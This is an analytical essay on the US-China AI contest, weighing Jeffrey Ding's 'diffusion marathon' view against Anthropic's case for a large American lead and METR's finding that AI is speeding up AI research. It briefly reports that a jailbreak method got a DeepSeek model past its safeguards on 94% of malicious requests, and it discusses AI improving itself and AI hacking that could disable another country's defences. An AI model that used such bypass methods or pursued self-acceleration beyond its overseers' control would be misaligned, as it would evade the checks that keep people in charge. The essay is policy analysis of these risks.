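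Some observers believe that China is already ahead or soon will be. TIME's *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future* suggests that China's bet on real-world use may prove decisive, and Counterpoint Research's *Measuring China's AI Diffusion Velocity Lead Over the US* (2026) claims in its title that China leads in the speed of AI diffusion. The Carnegie Endowment is more doubtful. It compares AI Plus to the "Internet Plus" policy of the 2010s, which helped transform China's digital economy, but points out that venture capital is now scarce.

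The available figures measure different things. The first three rows below come from surveys and estimates collected in CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. The last comes from China Innovation Watch, which compares a Chinese internet report with a St. Louis Federal Reserve survey.

| Measure | China (%) | United States (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI use, McKinsey survey, March 2025* | 56 | 57 |
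| Regular AI use for work, same survey* | 25 | 15 |
| Working-age people using AI, Microsoft, November 2025 | 15.4 | 26.3 |
| Generative AI users, late 2025 | 42.8 of the population | 54.6 of working-age adults |

*Greater China and North America.

In the last row, the Chinese rate is based on a population that includes children and pensioners, while the American rate excludes them. Microsoft's numbers imply that China has about 977 million working-age people. If all of China's 602 million reported users were working age, the rate would be 62%, higher than the American one. The true rate must be lower because some users are younger or older, but the comparison does not establish that China is behind. Microsoft's own estimate implies only 150 million Chinese users, a quarter of the reported number, so the two sources must count users very differently.

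The growth of AI use in China is easier to establish than its level. China's reported share of users rose by about 25 percentage points in 2025, while the American share rose by about 10. China Innovation Watch also reports that industrial use of AI jumped from 9.6% to 47.5% in a year. But a company may report using AI because a few employees have tried a chatbot, so the jump does not necessarily mean that AI has changed how factories work.

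Ding distrusts such numbers. He told UBS that when 90% of businesses in a sector report using AI, the figure probably misleads more than it informs. He prefers to look at job advertisements and at how much text companies pay AI models to process. His own figures on small Chinese firms probably came from asking companies too, so the same caution should apply to them. Willingness to pay is a better test, and the Chinese evidence on it is mixed. According to an article Ding summarised, the chatbot Doubao lost 6 million monthly users when it introduced paid subscriptions in 2026, but some of those who stayed wanted the price to go up.

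Ding has changed his description of Chinese companies more than he has changed his forecast. In the UBS interview, he said that DeepSeek and others showed China had "exceptional firms at the frontier". He still thought it would be "very surprising" for China to lead in diffusion and said the United States had a much larger margin for error. His main worry was that Washington would waste this advantage by restricting foreign students and cutting support for higher education.

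His forecast also assumes that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding replied that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He accepts that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development. But he points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. He thinks a whole economy would need far longer to make such adjustments.

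The experiment is weak evidence for a delay of decades, since better models may need less cleaning up. If AI systems do much of the work of integrating themselves into companies, a country's past record with cloud computing will be a poor guide to how quickly it will adopt AI, and a lead of a few months in models could matter more than Ding expects.

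## Is AI competition an arms race, or a race at all?

Ding makes three claims against the race narrative. He says it is inaccurate because AI competition has no finish line where one country wins for good. He says it does harm because it encourages governments to take reckless risks. And he says it leads Washington to choose the wrong policies. These claims are independent, so the narrative could be dangerous to repeat even if it were accurate.

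### How race talk could do harm

Zwetsloot and colleagues, including Ding, ended their 2018 Foreign Affairs essay by warning that exaggerating China's strength makes the debate about AI more zero-sum, whatever the writer intends. They thought Lee's own warning against zero-sum thinking came "too little, too late" given his book's title and tone. They feared that a return to a Cold War mindset could lead governments to deploy accident-prone weapons too early or inadvertently let dangerous capabilities spread. They still wanted the United States to compete by funding basic research, acting against illicit technology transfer and regulating AI in a supportive way. In his 2019 testimony, Ding advised the United States to guard against losing control of AI as well.

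The essay gave no example of race talk causing an accident, but officials have since said things that fit its prediction. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered AI integrated into a variety of military systems. Hegseth said "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI systems may not do what people want. Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety might leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Lobbyists also cited the race when they asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

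These statements show that people use the race to justify taking risks, but not that it is their real reason. A company that dislikes regulation would oppose it even if China had no AI industry. Arbel and Tokson write that a race can put real pressure on laboratories or just give them a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. If it is mostly an alibi, laboratories would still have a motive to neglect safety after the race talk ended, though they would have one less argument for doing so.

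### The diffusion marathon

In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding argued that the United States was preparing for the wrong race. National security officials imagined a sprint to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match or outdo people at almost any intellectual task, while Ding proposed a "diffusion marathon."

Ding distinguished between a sprint and a marathon in an interview, the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026). People who believe in the sprint expect one country to win within the next few years and gain a permanent technological lead and a decisive military advantage. In the marathon, both countries spread AI through their economies over decades, with no obvious finish line. Ding would judge their progress by whether breakthroughs reach small businesses in an inland province like Qinghai or a state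 like Iowa, where he grew up.

This view comes from his historical work on diffusion. In the interview, he used electricity as an example. The Soviet Union was a leading innovator, but by 1970 the United States had spread electricity more widely than any other country. Even in the United States, productivity did not rise until four decades after the first dynamo, because engineers first had to develop other inventions, such as steam turbines.

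Ding gave the Trump administration's AI action plan some credit for recognising slow adoption as the main bottleneck. But he compared this to treating a sprained ankle while the patient bleeds out, because he thought the administration had done much more to damage the spread of AI than to help it.

The length of the contest also affects whether export controls on chips are worthwhile. In his May 2026 newsletter, Ding warned that controls might speed up China's development of its own advanced chips and lead it to build supply chains that later controls cannot reach. These effects would take years to appear, so they matter a great deal if AI takes ten years or more to change national power, but much less if it does so by 2028. His policy advice therefore depends on his being right about the timing.

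### Anthropic's case for a large lead

Anthropic's *2028* paper, published in May 2026, argues for urgency partly because authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI may remove this limit. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and collect biometric data on a large scale. It wants democracies to build the most capable systems first so they can set the rules for using them.

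The paper treats compute as the most important input to AI. It cites a projection that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. More compute also lets laboratories run more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and Anthropic expects this effect to grow as AI models do more of the research.

According to the paper, Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind American ones by smuggling chips, using restricted chips in foreign data centres and distilling American models. If the United States stopped this, it might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If not, Chinese models might remain only a few months behind, and Beijing could use them faster in its economy, armed forces and hacking operations.

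Anthropic also argues that a large lead would be safer, because in a close contest companies would feel pressure to release models without proper testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. In 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. When US government testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

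The paper objects to the word "race" because the word wrongly suggests a finish line, yet the paper calls the contest for AI leadership in large part "a race for compute". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would profit from tighter controls, which is a reason to check its evidence carefully but not to reject it.

### Ding's reply

Ding answered about two weeks later, comparing the company's confidence to religious dogma and disputing seven of its assumptions.

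One was that transformative AI will arrive within about two years. Ding had heard since 2017 that AGI was two years away. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted in January 2025 that it would come in 2026 or 2027, and the company was now talking about 2028. But the paper says Anthropic expects such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which is consistent with the earlier dates. Past false alarms are a reason for caution, but settling the question also requires evidence about current progress.

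Anthropic said that armed forces could use new AI capabilities within weeks. Ding also noted that its source for this was a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has become very short. He thought people had exaggerated the role of AI in drones.

Ding also challenged the belief that China would make better use of AI models nearly as good as American ones, citing his forthcoming article in *Security Studies*. The article finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technologies, facilities and personnel between its armed forces and industry. This would weaken the case for Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for the military balance. It is less relevant to the concern about repression, because police can use AI on citizens even if most businesses do not use it.

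Ding agreed that AI surveillance was worrying, but he called it a "big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to permanent repression around the world. He rejected the idea that only two futures were possible. He cited the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who doubt that Chinese internet infrastructure makes governments more repressive unless they were already inclined that way. People once made the opposite mistake of expecting the internet to spread democracy. Ding's argument is a good reply to fears about Chinese exports, but it doesn't address the possibility that AI could replace human enforcers inside China.

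Ding conceded the most on hacking. Anthropic warned that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like its Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks, Beijing would have had access first. Ding saw "some validity" in this because China has rules on reporting software flaws to the government. But he said it was unclear who had to report what, and he doubted that AI would help attackers more than defenders. He also called Anthropic's assumption that Chinese laboratories depend on distillation unfounded, but offered no evidence on how heavily they rely on it.

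Ding also wasn't convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer. He quoted a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues, who found that adding more teams to an AI race makes things worse at low levels of capability but can make them better at higher ones. This is only indirect evidence on Anthropic's claim, which is about the distance between competitors rather than their number. His more practical objection was that tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, especially if inspectors later wanted to use features on the chips to verify an agreement. He accepted that the controls might still be worth it.

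This part of his reply fits awkwardly with the 2018 essay, in which he and his co-authors warned that race thinking would make governments deploy weapons too early. Anthropic worries about much the same pressure but attributes it to a close contest, whereas the essay attributed it to exaggerated beliefs about one. Pressure from either source might fall if everyone knew that the United States was far ahead. The disagreement is mainly about whether Washington can build such a lead without alarming Beijing and intensifying the contest.

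### What if AI speeds up AI research?

A reader who admired Ding's book objected in a comment under the newsletter that Ding had dismissed the possibility of very fast progress, apart from one sentence about recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI).

The strongest argument for a sprint is that AI could speed up its own development. Suppose an American laboratory is a few months ahead and its models take over much of its research. They help build better models, which speed up the research again. A competitor may do the same a few months later, but by then the leader could be far ahead. The laboratory itself is the main user, so the leader does not have to wait for factories or hospitals to adopt AI. If its systems could disable another country's defences, the lead would become a decisive strategic advantage.

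The first part of this process may have begun. The independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

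The exact figure is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate as a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

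Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would mean for the researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress in AI comes from more training compute and from better software. If compute normally contributes c to the rate of progress and software contributes s, doubling the total while compute grows as before requires software to contribute 2s + c, since

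(2s + c) + c = 2(s + c)

Software progress then has to be 2 + c/s times as fast, where c/s is compute's normal contribution divided by software's. This is 2.5 if compute contributes half as much as software and 3 if they contribute equally, which matches Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3. She widens this to between two and three because METR's figure is uncertain. She then assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally in software research, so with no extra compute, doubling progress takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she suggests that AI may now be speeding up researchers' work by a factor of ten. Anthropic employees informally report a factor of about twelve.

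Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" points to superintelligence within a year. But the calculation is very sensitive to METR's estimate. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the same method gives a labour factor of only about 2.6 to 3.2, before adjusting for harder ideas.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when AI has roughly doubled progress. In an amended securities filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

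METR studied one American company and did not measure whether its lead over China was growing. This matters because the American lead depends on both countries' pace. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. If both countries doubled their pace, China could remain seven months behind, but that gap would equal 14 months of progress at the old rate. If only the United States doubled its pace, its lead after a year would equal 19 months of progress at the old rate.

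Copying could keep the gap smaller. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge leaks so easily that a leader's progress often helps its rivals. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it kept its methods secret, but the release showed other companies that the approach worked. Anthropic seems to take this risk seriously, since it said it redacted METR's report to remove information that could speed up other developers. But rivals cannot distill a model they cannot access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that the companies' internal models are more powerful than their public ones. Comparisons of public models may therefore understate an American lead.

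Arbel and Tokson also expect diminishing returns to keep self-improvement from producing a lasting lead, with hardware and electricity as the final limits. Six months later, METR reported that it had found no strong diminishing returns or obvious bottlenecks so far. A hardware limit would help the United States for now because it has far more compute, although China may have the advantage in electricity.

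They are more convincing about the last step, from better AI to domination. Many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so even very advanced AI might be unable to disable them. A country that feared losing its deterrent might also attack before its rival was ready. METR's results concern the speed of research and do not show that anyone could overcome these obstacles. A temporary advantage in hacking is much easier to imagine and could still do serious damage.

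Ding argues that armies and whole economies take a long time to reorganise. That is a reasonable reply to someone who expects AI to transform every industry by 2028, but it does not address a lead that grows inside one laboratory, where the people who build the models also use them. His newsletter, which he wrote before METR's assessment came out, does not address that possibility either.

Accepting the argument does not have to mean racing harder. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

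### Governments that act as if they are racing

If officials believe in a race and spend money to win it, AI competition becomes at least partly a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the Biden administration came to see itself in a race with China towards AGI and used chips to slow China down. It names Eric Schmidt, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and RAND among those who appear to have influenced the administration. Views within the two institutions differed, as Ding has worked at the Georgetown centre and RAND published his paper on the marathon.

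In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) describe a cycle in which officials use the idea of a race to justify spending and restrictions, which others later cite as proof of the race. They compared reactions to DeepSeek, which had trained its model on Nvidia chips with specifications reduced to comply with American export controls. A US congressional committee treated DeepSeek's success as a sign that the controls leaked, while Chinese state media treated it as a sign that the controls had failed and that Chinese companies should innovate on their own. Both reactions encouraged more of the same policy.

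Their comparison shows how easily each side can fit the same event into its own story. It is weaker evidence that the stories cause the spending, because companies also build data centres to serve paying customers.

China may not be running the same race. An article in War on the Rocks finds little public evidence that Beijing regards an AGI breakthrough elsewhere as a serious medium-term threat, and suggests that Chinese policy is closer to Ding's marathon. *China Is Running Multiple AI Races*, from Brookings, similarly describes Chinese developers pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry. Many Americans assume that China would race regardless of what the United States did. The essay *counter considerations on ai arms races* points out that "AI race" has long been ambiguous and could mean a bid for world domination or ordinary economic competition.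 Evidence that China wants to sell more AI products does not show that it is trying to dominate the world.

The two governments also talk to each other about AI, and Liu and Widder expected Trump and Xi Jinping to continue those talks at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. Such talks would make little sense if each side's gain were always the other's loss.

Ding can accept much of this objection, since he has warned for years that exaggeration and misperception could make competition worse. Governments can do real harm by racing even if there is no finish line. But neither the 2018 essay nor the 2026 newsletter explains how one country could safely stop if the other continued.

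### Is a marathon still a race?

Ding calls the marathon a race. The summary of his RAND paper describes it as a more suitable "race format", and he told the South China Morning Post that it was the "one type of race" for which the United States should optimise. He said he wanted to clear up confusion about what the two countries were competing for. He therefore objects to the arms race and the sprint, and can't consistently object to all racing language. Anthropic agrees with him that there is no finish line and is more critical of the word "race" than he is.

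The word also fits his theory in one respect. He studies the rise and fall of great powers, and a country can only rise relative to others. AI could make both countries richer, but they can't both become the leading power. A marathon gives them more time and more ways to benefit from each other's inventions than a sprint would, but they would still be rivals, and politicians could use that rivalry to stir up the zero-sum thinking he warned about in 2018. Ding's explanation of why he prefers this kind of race doesn't address that risk.

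Others see more than one race. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five between the United States and China, including races to innovate and to integrate AI into the economy. In a discussion for the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa separates frontier capabilities, diffusion at home and diffusion abroad. On these accounts, a sprint and a marathon can happen at the same time. Washington would then have to decide what to do about policies that help in one and hurt in the other. Chip controls, for example, might slow Chinese laboratories now but give China a stronger chip industry later.
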